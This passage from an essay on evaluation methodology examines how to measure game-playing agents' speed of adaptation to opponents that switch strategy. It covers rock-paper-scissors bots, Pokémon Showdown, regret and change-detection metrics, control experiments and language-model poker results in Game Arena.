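Most of the drop from 69.1% to 55.7% occurs because the predicted bot is new. Giving that bot a new opponent lowers accuracy by only about two points. The network still did much better than guessing, so the held-out bots share some patterns with the others.

An agent that trained against all 43 bots earned about 220 points a match against them. Similar agents that trained against 33 of the bots earned 120 to 130 against the other ten. Also training the agent to name the bot it was facing added 11 to 16 points against held-out bots.

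Even this split is easier than it looks, because some of the bots are near-copies of each other. MARBLE and GRANITE average 148.7 and 149.3 points against the field, with largest losses of 241.0 and 241.8. PIEDRA and SWEETROCK match almost as closely, as do MARKOV5 and MARKOVBAILS. A random split often puts one bot of a pair in training and the other in the test, so part of the 120 to 130 points probably comes from opponents that are new only in the first or second sense. A stricter test would group the bots into families and hold out whole families.

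It is harder to establish that an opponent is new to a language model. The bots and descriptions of how they work have been public for years, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that their model's training data probably covered strategies for the game. Their best program by average return, at 238.3 points a match, combines 32 predictors much as Iocaine Powder and Greenberg do. To be sure that a language model has never seen an opponent, a tester has to write a new one and keep it private.

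### When the opponent switches

Lanctot and colleagues describe bots that change tactics when they are losing, but none that changes at a hidden, random moment. A tester who wants opponents that switch this way has to add them, for example by making R226BOT start playing mostly paper partway through a match.

If the switch always comes after round 500, an agent can learn when to change its play instead of learning to detect the switch. An agent that plays rock for 500 rounds and scissors for the next 500 collects the full 400 points, more than any agent that has to detect the switch. If the switch comes after round 400 instead, this agent plays rock for 100 rounds too many and loses 80 points compared with a perfect reply. If it comes after round 600, the agent changes to scissors 100 rounds too early and loses 40. An agent that weighs the evidence for the two known strategies, assuming a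 1% chance of a switch each round, loses about 8 points to delay wherever the switch falls.

If the changes follow a fixed pattern, an agent can also learn what the new strategy will be. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a paper on language-model agents, uses test scenarios in which an agent repeatedly meets seven bots, some of which change their move after exactly two interactions. They switch from rock to scissors, from paper to rock, or from scissors to paper. The new move always beats the best reply to the old one, so an agent that keeps playing that reply loses, which makes the test sensitive. But an agent trained on these scenarios could learn to answer rock with paper twice and then play rock, without noticing the change.

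Random timing removes the clue only if every round has the same small chance of a switch, however long ago the last one occurred. If the tester instead places exactly one switch in each 1,000-round match, with every round equally likely, an agent that has seen no switch by round 900 knows that one is coming within 100 rounds. A constant chance also produces some very short stretches between switches. With a 1% chance per round, stretches average 100 rounds, but about one in ten lasts ten rounds or fewer, too short for most agents to adapt.

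Shukla and colleagues combined the two methods, with a switch every 200 rounds and a 1% chance of a switch in any other round, and scored the 100 rounds after each switch. About 63% of 100-round stretches would contain at least one random switch, so their results reflect play under frequent change more than recovery from a single change. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) changed the opponent's strategy only once, in the middle of a game. This produces a clean recovery curve, but an agent can assume that no more changes will follow the first.

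A test also favours agents that happen to assume the same chance of a switch. A 1% chance per round suits an agent built around 1% and penalises one built around 0.1%, although the second would do better against opponents that rarely change. Running the test at two or three rates avoids tuning it to one design. Some matches should contain no switch, because only these show how much false alarms reduce an agent's performance.

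A second switch in the opponent's strategy can test memory, if the opponent returns to an earlier strategy, or learning, if it adopts a new one. Suppose the bot plays scissors-heavy for 200 rounds, then paper-heavy for 200. In one version of the test it then returns to scissors-heavy, and in the other it becomes rock-heavy, which the agent has not faced. The first two stretches are identical in both versions, and the best response earns 0.4 a round against each of the three biases, so any difference in the third stretch comes from whether the opponent's strategy is old or new.

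| Agent | Rounds to adapt when the bot returns to scissors-heavy | Rounds to adapt when the bot becomes rock-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all past moves and plays the best response | 200 | 200 |
| Weighs the scissors-heavy and paper-heavy strategies | About 10 | Never |

The counting agent is slow but treats returning and new strategies alike, because it keeps no separate record of earlier strategies. The second agent is twenty times faster at recall but cannot learn a reply to the rock-heavy bot, whose strategy is not on its list. A test that used only returns to old strategies would rank it far ahead. An agent such as BPR+, which can add new strategies to its library, should fall between the two when the opponent is new, and this design would measure how fast it adapts.

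### How much each opponent counts

An average over opponents weights them equally, so the ranking of agents depends on which opponents the tester includes more than once. In the table below, one agent always plays rock. The other plays at random for 500 rounds while counting the opponent's moves, then plays the best response for the remaining 500. The entries are expected points over a 1,000-round match.

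| Opponent | Always rock | Counts, then exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Scissors-heavy bot | +400 | +200 |
| Paper-heavy bot | −400 | +200 |
| Rock-heavy bot | 0 | +200 |
| Average over the three bots | 0 | +200 |
| Average after adding four copies of the scissors-heavy bot | +229 | +200 |

The agent that adapts is clearly better against the original three opponents. After the tester adds four copies of one weak bot, the agent that never adapts ranks first, although neither agent has changed. Adding copies does not change an agent's largest loss, since always-rock still loses 400 points to the paper-heavy bot. A score that subtracts the largest loss is therefore harder to distort than an average.

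In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, two thirds of Chinchilla's average return comes from six of the 43 bots, and it won more than 840 points from each of them. It averages 79 points against the other 37. Five of those first six follow simple rules, such as always playing rock or cycling through the three moves. A large total return therefore mostly measures how well an agent spots very obvious patterns. Testers who care about subtler opponents should report results for them separately.

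Ratings have the same weakness. Elo, the system used in chess, gives every player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that an agent's Elo rating is inflated by adding copies of opponents it easily beats. A single number also cannot represent rock-paper-scissors relations between agents, which occur even among strong programs. In their comparison of three Go programs, one version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the other version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

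Their remedy, Nash averaging, chooses the weights by solving a game. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the results table, trying to beat the other's pick. An agent's weight is the probability that a player picks it at equilibrium. In a tournament between always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, each gets a weight of one third and scores 0. If a second always-scissors joins, a plain average over opponents raises always-rock to +0.33 a round and lowers always-paper to −0.33. Nash averaging splits the one-third weight between the two always-scissors agents, so every score stays at 0. The original method covers two-player zero-sum results. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this immunity to copies to games with more players and games that are not zero-sum.

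Including copies of a strategy is not always a mistake, however. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method that ignores copies leaves the tester no way to mark some tasks as more important than others, and that Nash averaging can end up evaluating agents on only a few tasks despite plenty of other data. If five in seven real opponents favour scissors, always-rock does earn more against them, and the weighted average in the table above is the right one. When the tester knows which opponents the agent will meet, the weights should reflect them. Otherwise, equal weight for each distinct strategy is a reasonable default, with the result against each strategy reported alongside the average.

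### A field that changes: Pokémon battles

The 43 bots play today as they did when they were written, but human players change their strategies. In competitive Pokémon, two players with hidden teams choose moves simultaneously for roughly 20 to 100 turns. Players keep inventing new strategies, and the community's governing body changes which creatures each competition allows. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator with thousands of daily players. The simulator's public rankings are a poor test on their own because opponents are anonymous, ratings are noisy, and the pool of players keeps changing. An agent's rating may fall because its opponents have improved, even if it plays exactly as before.

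Karten and colleagues moved the test to a separate server where only AI agents play. Their own baseline agents stay connected, so all entrants have a shared set of opponents. Each agent's policy stays fixed during evaluation. Their main rating uses all of an agent's battles and requires at least 250. During the practice stage of their 2025 competition, teams could freely open new accounts to reset their ratings. For the qualifying stage, the organisers allowed one account per team, so that no team could try several accounts and keep the one that had been luckiest.

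They also kept some strong baselines private, and teams could play against these only on the server. Many teams finished slightly above the best public baseline. Those that could compete with the private baselines finished clearly ahead of the rest and qualified for the final tournament. The many finishes just above the best public baseline may reflect tuning against known opponents. However, 13 of the 16 qualifying places went to teams that had built on the public baselines, so the lower-placed teams may have started from the same baselines and improved on them only slightly.

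The choice of rating formula affected the order too. Karten and colleagues compared four formulas on more than 1.6 million matches. All four gave the same top three agents, but their rankings differed systematically from fourth place down. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) found in simulations that rankings of eight agents became less accurate, especially near the top, after eight near-copies were added to the group.

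Keeping the same opponents makes ratings comparable, but it also removes the changes that an adaptive agent would have to cope with. Some Pokémon agents depend on knowledge of the teams currently in use. Foul Play, which won one of the two formats, guesses the opponent's hidden team from statistics on commonly used teams, then narrows the guess as the battle reveals more. Those statistics go out of date when players switch to different teams. A test against fixed opponents cannot measure how quickly such an agent recovers, and its place in the public rankings also depends on how much other players improve.

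Entering a frozen baseline in the public rankings alongside the agent can help separate changes in the agent from changes in the field. Suppose the baseline's win rate falls from 50% to 45% over three months while the agent's falls from 60% to 58%. Because the baseline has not changed, its 5-point drop measures how much harder the field has become for a player that does not adapt. The agent dropped only 2 points. Both need to play in the same weeks, and several baselines with different styles would be better than one, because a change in popular strategies may hurt one style and help another.

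A tester can also change the opponents in stages. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) worry that programs developed against fixed opponents will overfit to those opponents' flaws. In their system, candidate programs compete against one frozen opponent until they stop improving. The best candidate then becomes the next frozen opponent, after a separate tournament has confirmed its strength. Li and colleagues rank candidates only within a stage, since a score of 60% against a weak opponent and 60% against its successor indicate different levels of strength.

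## Calculating adaptation speed from the record of play

There are several ways to calculate adaptation speed from the moves and payoffs recorded in a test match, and they often give different results.

Suppose two agents have settled on rock against the scissors-heavy bot (20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors), and the bot then becomes paper-heavy (20% rock, 60% paper, 20% scissors). Both agents earn −0.4 a round until they respond. Agent A responds after 10 rounds but hedges, playing scissors half the time and a random move otherwise, which earns 0.2 a round. Agent B responds after 100 rounds, then always plays scissors and earns 0.4 a round.

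### The payoff curve and the horizon

The most informative record is the average payoff in each round since the switch:

payoff curve at round k = average, over all matches, of the payoff in the k-th round after the switch

This average can mislead if an agent behaves differently from match to match. An agent that changes to scissors immediately in half its matches and never changes in the other half has a flat curve at 0, just like an agent that always plays at random. Plotting the spread of results across matches shows the difference.

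The curve's total depends on the horizon n, the number of rounds the tester counts. When n is at least 100, A's total is 0.2n − 6 and B's is 0.4n − 80.

| Rounds counted since the switch | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | −40 |
| 200 | 34 | 0 |
| 370 | 68 | 68 |
| 500 | 94 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 320 |

A leads at horizons below 370 rounds, and B leads at longer ones. Given enough time, a slow learner that levels off slightly higher collects more total reward than a fast one. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes the same effect in agents that carry skills from one task to another.

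If the tester knows how often real opponents switch, that rate can replace the arbitrary horizon. Suppose the opponent has the same small chance of switching in every round, and each agent responds to every switch as it did to the first. Each round of the curve can then be weighted by the chance that the opponent has not yet switched again. With this weighting, A earns more if switches are less than about 313 rounds apart on average, and B earns more if they are further apart.

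Ratios of totals are less reliable than differences. After 500 rounds B has earned 28% more than A. If the game instead awarded 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the same play would give B 620 points and A 594, and B's lead would shrink to 4%. Taylor and Stone give the same warning about ratios of total reward.

### Rounds until a threshold

Many papers report how long an agent takes to reach a set level of payoff:

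recovery time = first round after the switch at which the recent average payoff reaches the threshold and stays there for K rounds

With a threshold of 0, A recovers after 10 rounds and B after 100. With a threshold of 0.3, B still takes 100 rounds and A never recovers. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that time to threshold can measure either mastery or the ability to generalise, depending on the threshold. Taylor and Stone suggest trying a range of thresholds, although this produces a curve and the tester may have wanted a single number.

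A threshold set at the average score of the competing agents, as in the experiments of Jing and colleagues, is especially unstable. The final payoffs of A and B average 0.3, which A never reaches. Adding two agents that play at random and earn 0 lowers the average to 0.15, and A then recovers ten times as fast as B.

The averaging window also affects the result. With a 20-round window that starts at the switch, the average turns positive at round 24 for A and round 111 for B. If the window reaches back before the switch, earlier winnings keep the average positive for the first nine rounds of losses, so a rule that counts any positive average as recovery would record an immediate recovery for both agents. A shorter window reduces these problems, but a few lucky rounds can then be mistaken for recovery.

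Hu and colleagues, whose poker agent has a limited allowance for departing from equilibrium play, count an agent as recovered when its recent gain over the equilibrium strategy stays positive for a set number of hands. This threshold is low, and it ranks agents differently than winnings do. A plain best response gained the most against weak opponents, 0.110, but took 44.6 hands to recover. Their own agent gained 0.072 and recovered in 8.9 hands. The equilibrium strategy is listed with a recovery time of more than 64 hands, even though it had nothing to recover from, because its gain over itself is always 0.

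Recovery time can still show differences that average winnings miss. When Hu and colleagues removed their agent's detector for changes in the opponent, the agent's gain against weak opponents fell only slightly, from 0.072 to 0.068, but its recovery time rose from 8.9 to 24.9 hands.

Some matches end before the agent recovers. Hu and colleagues record these matches as unfinished and report them separately. If they were left out, an agent that recovers in 5 rounds in half its matches and never in the rest would average 5 rounds, and would look four times as fast as an agent that always recovers in 20. Reporting the share of matches in which the agent has recovered by each round avoids this problem.

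### Detection delay and false alarms

An agent with an explicit detector gives the tester a more direct measure, the detection delay. An agent that raised alarms constantly would have a very short delay, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a survey of methods for spotting changes in streams of data, give the standard pair of definitions:

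- The average run length to a false alarm is the expected number of rounds before an alarm if the opponent never switches.
- The average detection delay is the expected number of rounds from the switch to the alarm, in matches with no alarm before the switch. The tester takes the moment of switching that gives the longest delay.

The cumulative sum (CuSum), one of the oldest detectors, is easy to run by hand here. Its count rises by 1 when the bot plays paper, falls by 1 when the bot plays scissors and never drops below 0. CuSum raises an alarm when the count reaches a chosen limit. Halme and Koivunen cite a proof that, if the strategies before and after the switch are both known, no detector with the same run length to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay.

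The table gives the results for the rock-paper-scissors bot. The agent loses 0.8 points for each round of delay. After a false alarm, it loses 0.4 points per round until a second detector, which tests for the opposite change, switches it back.

| Limit | Average rounds to a false alarm | Average delay in rounds | Points lost to delay per switch | Points lost to false alarms per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
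| 3 | 90 | 6.3 | 5 | 26 |
| 4 | 290 | 8.8 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 895 | 11.3 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 2,715 | 13.8 | 11 | 2 |

If the bot switches once in 1,000 rounds, the slowest detector in the table loses the fewest points, about 13 in total, while the fastest loses 31.

The trade-off follows a general law. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay grows in proportion to

ln(average rounds to a false alarm) / I

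where I is the KL divergence between the new strategy and the old one, or the average evidence that each round supplies. For the bot, I is 0.44 nats, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 5 more rounds of delay. A smaller change in the opponent's strategy has a smaller I and takes longer to detect, however good the agent is. Comparing detection delays from two papers therefore means little if their opponents changed by different amounts.

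Mridul and colleagues combine detection delay and false alarms in one score, the share of time steps on which their detector assumed the right strategy, so the score does not show which kind of error occurred. If the opponent switches strategy every 100 steps, a detector with a 10-step delay and no false alarms scores 90%, and so does one with a 2-step delay that spends 8 steps on false alarms. The score also depends on how often the opponent switches, since the first detector would score 95% if switches came every 200 steps.

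Good detection does not ensure quick recovery. Hu and colleagues tested four kinds of change and scored detection by the chance that the detector rates a moment after the change as more suspicious than one before it. The detector scored highest, at 0.90, when the opponent baited the agent with one style of play and then switched, but the agent also took longest to recover from this change, at 11.9 hands. The detector scored lowest, at 0.86, when the opponent drifted gradually, yet the agent recovered fastest, in 8.1 hands. An agent probably loses less during a gradual drift because its old strategy still partly works.

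### Share of the available gain

Payoffs from different opponents are hard to compare, because some opponents offer much more to win. The usual remedy is to scale each result:

share captured = (agent's payoff − equilibrium payoff) / (best-response payoff − equilibrium payoff)

All three payoffs must come from the same opponent over the same rounds. Over 200 rounds after the switch, a best response earns 80 points and equilibrium play earns 0, so A gets 43% of the available gain and B gets none. Over 500 rounds, A gets 47% and B gets 60%.

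The equilibrium payoff here is what an equilibrium player earns against this opponent. It is always 0 in rock-paper-scissors but not in poker. In Ganzfried's Kuhn poker test, a tester who measured from 0 would credit the best equilibrium strategy with 30% of the available gain (0.173 of 0.576 per hand), even though that strategy never adapts.

The formula also needs the true best response, and underestimating its payoff inflates every agent's share of the gain. Suppose the best reply the tester finds to the paper-heavy bot earns only 0.3. In its final state, A then appears to capture 67% of the gain instead of 50%, and B appears to capture 133%. A share above 100% shows that the estimate is too low, but the estimate can be too low even when no share exceeds 100%.

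Estimates this weak occur in practice. Lanctot and colleagues found that even the most damaging of their 43 bots wins on average only about three quarters as much as a trained exploiter, and sometimes about half. If the estimate were half the true value, A would appear to play perfectly. The error varies between opponents, so it can also change how agents rank when a tester averages their shares. A tester can calculate the best response exactly for a bot with known probabilities.

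The share of the available gain that an agent wins is unstable when little gain is available. Against a bot that plays 33% rock, 34% paper and 33% scissors, a best response earns 0.01 a round. Luck typically moves an agent's average over 1,000 rounds by about 0.026, so its share could easily come out at +260% or −260%. Dividing the total gain over all opponents by the total available gain avoids giving such cases undue weight.

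### Regret

Regret is the payoff an agent missed compared with a stated alternative. Write x for the agent's strategy, y for the opponent's and u for the agent's expected payoff, with a subscript t for the round. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) uses the two standard versions, which in this notation are:

external (or static) regret = max over x of Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

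dynamic regret = Σ max over x of u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

Static regret compares the agent with the best single strategy for the whole match, while dynamic regret compares it with the best strategy in each round.

Suppose the match lasts 1,000 rounds, the bot switches after round 500, and A and B both earn 200 points from rock in the first half. A finishes with 294 points and B with 320. A fictitious player, which responds to its counts of all past moves, finishes with about 200. External regret compares each agent with the best single strategy, which is always scissors and earns 0 before the switch and 200 after it. The fictitious player's external regret is therefore about 0, and A's and B's are negative, so by this measure none of the three underperformed. Dynamic regret compares them with a player that changes from rock to scissors at the switch and earns 400. The fictitious player's dynamic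 regret is about 200, A's is 106 and B's is 80.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes guarantees on dynamic regret as strictly stronger than those on external regret, because the comparison player has more freedom. But no agent can keep dynamic regret low against every opponent, and *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that in the worst case it must grow in proportion to the length of play. For example, if an opponent commits to a new randomly chosen move each round, the comparison player wins every round, while any real agent averages 0. Theoretical guarantees therefore allow more regret when the comparison player's strategy moves more. The equivalent in a test is to report the number of switches alongside the regret.

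A similar problem arises if a tester computes dynamic regret from the bot's actual moves instead of its probabilities. Every move can be beaten, so the comparison player would earn 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds, and even an agent that always knew the bot's probabilities would have a regret of about 600.

Two alternatives lie between these extremes. Adaptive regret, described in *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023), applies the external comparison to every stretch of consecutive rounds. It reveals the fictitious player's failure between rounds 500 and 750, when it loses 100 points and always playing scissors would have won 100. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the agent cannot see the opponent's moves, and where low external regret may take impractically long to achieve. It starts from a weaker comparison,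 with the value of the game, and strengthens it by assuming that the opponent can choose only among strategies it actually used. Against the two bots, playing rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds gives the best guarantee, earning 0.133 a round against either one.

| Comparison player | Its points over 1,000 rounds | A's regret | B's regret | Fictitious player's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
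| Equilibrium play | 0 | −294 | −320 | −200 |
| Best guarantee against the two strategies used | 133 | −161 | −187 | −67 |
| Best single strategy | 200 | −94 | −120 | 0 |
| Best strategy in each round | 400 | 106 | 80 | 200 |

The three agents rank in the same order in every row because the comparison player's points are the same for all of them. The kind of regret affects whether an agent seems to have adapted well, but only a different horizon can change which of these agents is ahead.

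Dividing dynamic regret by the points lost per round of delay, here 0.8, also gives a delay in rounds. B's regret of 80 converts to 100 rounds, which is its actual delay. A's regret of 106 converts to about 132 rounds, although A responded after 10, because its hedging keeps losing points. After only 200 rounds, A's result would be about 58 rounds.

All these formulas treat the opponent's moves as given, but an opponent that learns would have moved differently if the agent had played differently. Policy regret corrects for this.

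### A switch in the prisoner's dilemma

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) measured how quickly players recovered after their opponent switched strategy once, midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The paper reports that a language model took 3.7 rounds to recover and ten human players took 5.4.

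The main problem is that a strategy counts as recovered when its rate of cooperation returns to its level before the switch, which can be the wrong target. If the opponent has changed from cooperating to always defecting, cooperation now earns 0 per round and defection earns 1, so an agent should stop cooperating for good. With 25 rounds left, an agent that starts defecting after two rounds earns 23 but never counts as recovered, while an agent that never notices the change and keeps cooperating earns 0 and has nothing to recover from.

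When opponents switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly climbed back. The researchers treat this as adjustment, even though each extra act of cooperation loses the models a point against an opponent that keeps defecting. Comparing the models' payoff after the switch with that of the best response to the new strategy would show whether they were improving.

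Other parts of the paper make the comparison with people hard to interpret:

- The abstract describes the language models as rivalling or surpassing human adaptability. The list of contributions describes them as worse than humans at adapting.
- The introduction mentions a difference of 24.5 rounds between humans and models, which does not fit recovery times of 3.7 and 5.4. In a 50-round game, only 25 rounds follow the switch.
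- The results include recovery times for opponents that never switched, 2.1 rounds for the model and 3.2 for people. Some of the reported time after a switch may therefore have nothing to do with the switch.
- The text credits people with more cooperation after the switch, but the reported rates are 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model.
- A player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 3.66 points, by earning 3 from every cooperation and 5 from every defection. The reported average for the model is 4.01, so the two figures must cover different rounds or one of them is wrong.

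The paper's checklist also states that the research used no human subjects. Even with an adequate sample size, which the next section discusses, these results could not show whether models or people adapted faster.

*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) used a similar design with a better measure of adaptation. Language-model agents played 50 rounds against a scripted opponent whose character changed at round 25, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. The researchers measured how often each agent chose the optimal move after the change and how far its payoff fell short of the optimal strategy's. Agents that kept an explicit estimate of the opponent's character took longer to adopt the optimal response than agents that did not. When a cooperative opponent turned uncooperative, the agents with estimates often kept proposing joint plans for several rounds and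 justified them with old evidence. A measure based on restoring cooperation would have counted this persistence in their favour.

### A minimum report

A published test should include at least the full payoff curve, totals at two horizons, and the payoff in the first round after the switch.

The curve should start before the switch, to show how well the agent was doing, and continue until it levels off. Readers can then calculate a recovery time for any threshold and a total for any horizon. The same plot should show the best-response and equilibrium payoffs, with a note on how the tester obtained the best response.

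The two horizons should be far apart. The shorter one can match the shortest stretch the agent is likely to face between switches, and the longer one should extend well past the point where the curve flattens. If the ranking of two agents reverses between the horizons, as it does for A and B, the tester should report where their curves cross instead of naming a winner.

The first-round payoff, averaged over many matches, separates adaptation from a lucky starting strategy. The table also includes an agent that always plays scissors.

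| Agent | Payoff just before the switch | Payoff in the first round after it | Total after 200 rounds | Total after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.4 | 34 | 94 |
| B | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 120 |
| Always scissors | 0 | +0.4 | 80 | 200 |

Always-scissors has the highest total at both horizons, no dynamic regret after the switch and a recovery time of one round. It earned the full 0.4 in the first round after the switch, before it could have seen any evidence of a change, so none of that payoff came from adapting.

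## Telling adaptation apart from skill and luck

The always-scissors agent earned the full 0.4 points a round after the switch without learning anything during the match. A high score can come from adapting, from play that was already strong in the first round, from knowing in advance what kind of opponent to expect, or from luck. To separate these causes, a tester runs the same agent again with one thing changed, over enough matches to tell a real difference from chance.

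### Controls and what they rule out

Three agents play long matches against the scissors-heavy bot (20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors). One always plays rock. The warm-up agent plays at random for ten rounds and then always plays rock, whatever the opponent has done. The counting agent also plays at random for ten rounds, then plays the best response to its counts of the opponent's moves. Late in the match, all three earn about 0.4 a round.

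| Agent | Late in a normal match | First ten rounds | With its history hidden | With the history of a rock-heavy bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Warm-up agent | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Counting agent | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Hiding the history removes everything the agent learned during the match, leaving only skill and prior knowledge. This control shows that the always-rock agent does not adapt. *AlphaExploitem* hid earlier hands from its poker agent, which kept about half of its winnings in Leduc hold'em. But the warm-up agent passes this test, although it knows nothing about its opponent. A language model might behave similarly if a long record of play helped it understand the rules or format of the game.

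A tester can identify the warm-up agent by swapping in another opponent's history of the same length and format. The counting agent, given the rock-heavy bot's history, plays paper and loses 0.4 a round to the bot it is facing. The tester should score only the first rounds after the swap, because an agent that allows for changes in its opponents will soon detect that the history doesn't match its current opponent.

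In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this control in Minecraft. A team of two language-model players competed for points against scripted teams in two-minute games, revising its notes on tactics between games. After five games against one scripted team, the researchers saved the notes and used them to start a separate sixth game against each scripted team. The language-model team won 47% of games against the team it had practised on, outscoring it by an average of 1.53 points. Against the others, it won 38% and trailed by an average of 2.84 points. Every scripted team served as both a practised and a new opponent, so differences in difficulty between them do not explain the gap. The language-model team also did better against new opponents than it had in its first game, so some of what it learned was about the game in general.

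The evidence is limited, however. Five scripted teams, two scenarios and three repetitions give 30 games against the familiar opponent and 120 against the others. With so few games, the gap of nine percentage points in win rate has a standard error of about ten points. The gap of 4.37 points a game may be more reliable, but Schipper and colleagues do not report its spread.

This control is evidence of adaptation only if the agent's results get worse, since its behaviour can change without affecting how well it plays. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a two-move game of hide-and-seek against programs that hold explicit beliefs about what the other player will do, and gave language models either the program's true beliefs or shuffled ones. A model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning made different moves with the two versions in 10.3% of decisions,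 but the true beliefs did not clearly improve its predictions. Only GPT-5.4 clearly benefited from the content of the beliefs, with the true ones reducing its expected loss from poor moves by 0.30 points a decision in a game where each round is worth plus or minus 1.

In a third control, the tester freezes the agent's strategy partway through the match. If the agent updates its weights, the tester stops the updates, and if it reads the record of play, the tester stops adding to the record. If the frozen copy's payoff keeps rising, the opponent has become easier to beat, and the rise is not due to the agent's adaptation.

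Freezing an agent at several points also measures how quickly it adapts. For example, a version of the counting agent that follows its counts from the second round earns an average of 0.16 a round against the scissors-heavy bot when frozen after one round. When frozen after ten rounds, it earns 0.33, which is more than 80% of what a best response would earn.

Comparing early rounds with late ones needs no extra matches and rules out any advantage the agent had from the start. But it does not distinguish the counting agent from the warm-up agent, and scores may also rise because the opponent's play deteriorates. It can also miss adaptation that finishes within the early window. In the Minecraft tests, results peaked in the first or second game and then dropped sharply, so the measured change depends on which games are compared.

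None of these controls separates general skill from a lucky guess about the opponent, since an agent can have both from the first round. The tester can separate them by varying the opponent's bias. For example, always playing rock averages 0 over the scissors-heavy, paper-heavy and rock-heavy bots.

The names of the moves can affect the result. In one experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a player with extra information about past play averaged 2.60 points and its opponent 1.38. After changing the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, the researchers concluded that the lead had come from favourable starting behaviour, not from the extra information.

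### Game Arena's poker matches

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play each other at chess, poker and the social-deduction game Werewolf. It started with chess in 2025. Announcing the addition of Werewolf and poker the following February, Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, wrote that poker requires models to adapt to their opponents' playing styles. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe how they designed the poker test to measure this:

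- Two models play no-limit Texas hold'em in matches of 100 hands. Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).
- At every decision, the model sees the full text of all earlier hands in the match.
- After each hand, both players see each other's cards, even if someone folded. This removes the problem of hidden cards and gives the models more evidence than ordinary poker would.
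- The prompt tells the model to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.
- The same 100 deals appear in two matches, with the players' seats and cards swapped.

Ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model, for a total of 900,000 hands. Each model played about 180,000 hands in 1,800 matches. The table gives their win rates in big blinds won per 100 hands (BB/100).

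| Model | BB/100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

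These figures are averages over all 100 hands of a match, so they combine how well a model played from the first hand with how much it improved. GPT-5.2 could have reached its 47 BB/100 with a strategy that never changed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish results for every pairing and detailed statistics on opening play, but they don't report win rates by hand number or any run with the history hidden. For chess, they plot how each model's advantage grows over a game. They released the complete record of the poker hands on Kaggle, so anyone can compare early hands with late ones.

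Grok 4's results show how hard overall win rates are to interpret. It had the third-highest win rate but a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. When the opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, far more often than any other model. The re-raising could be a learned response to weak opponents or a fixed aggressive style that happens to work against them.

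Grok 4 ranks very differently in a test that leaves no room for adaptation. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models each play 5,000 separate hands, with no history, against a program that plays close to equilibrium and never adjusts. Of the three models that also played in Game Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22 BB/100, Gemini 3 Pro lost 30 and Grok 4 lost 60, about as much as an agent that folded whenever it could. In Game Arena, Grok 4 did best of the three. It may rank higher there because it adapts well or because its fixed style suits weak opponents. The two tests also used different prompts and stack sizes, which may have affected the order. Running Grok 4 in Game Arena with its history hidden would help show whether adaptation explains its higher rank.

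The hand record in Game Arena names both players, for example "GPT-5 mini" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5", so a model may start with expectations about its opponent. Neutral labels would remove this clue. Both players can also adapt, and every big blind that one wins the other loses, so the ten win rates add up to zero. If all the models adapted equally well, their win rates could stay the same from the first hand to the hundredth. Comparing early and late hands therefore shows only which models adapt better than their opponents.

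### What 180,000 hands can detect

The published interval for GPT-5.2 allows a rough estimate of how precisely a tester could compare its win rate in hands 1 to 25 of every match with its win rate in hands 76 to 100.

1. The interval for all 180,000 hands is 47 ± 7 BB/100.
2. Each quarter contains 45,000 hands. A quarter of the data makes the interval twice as wide, or ±14.
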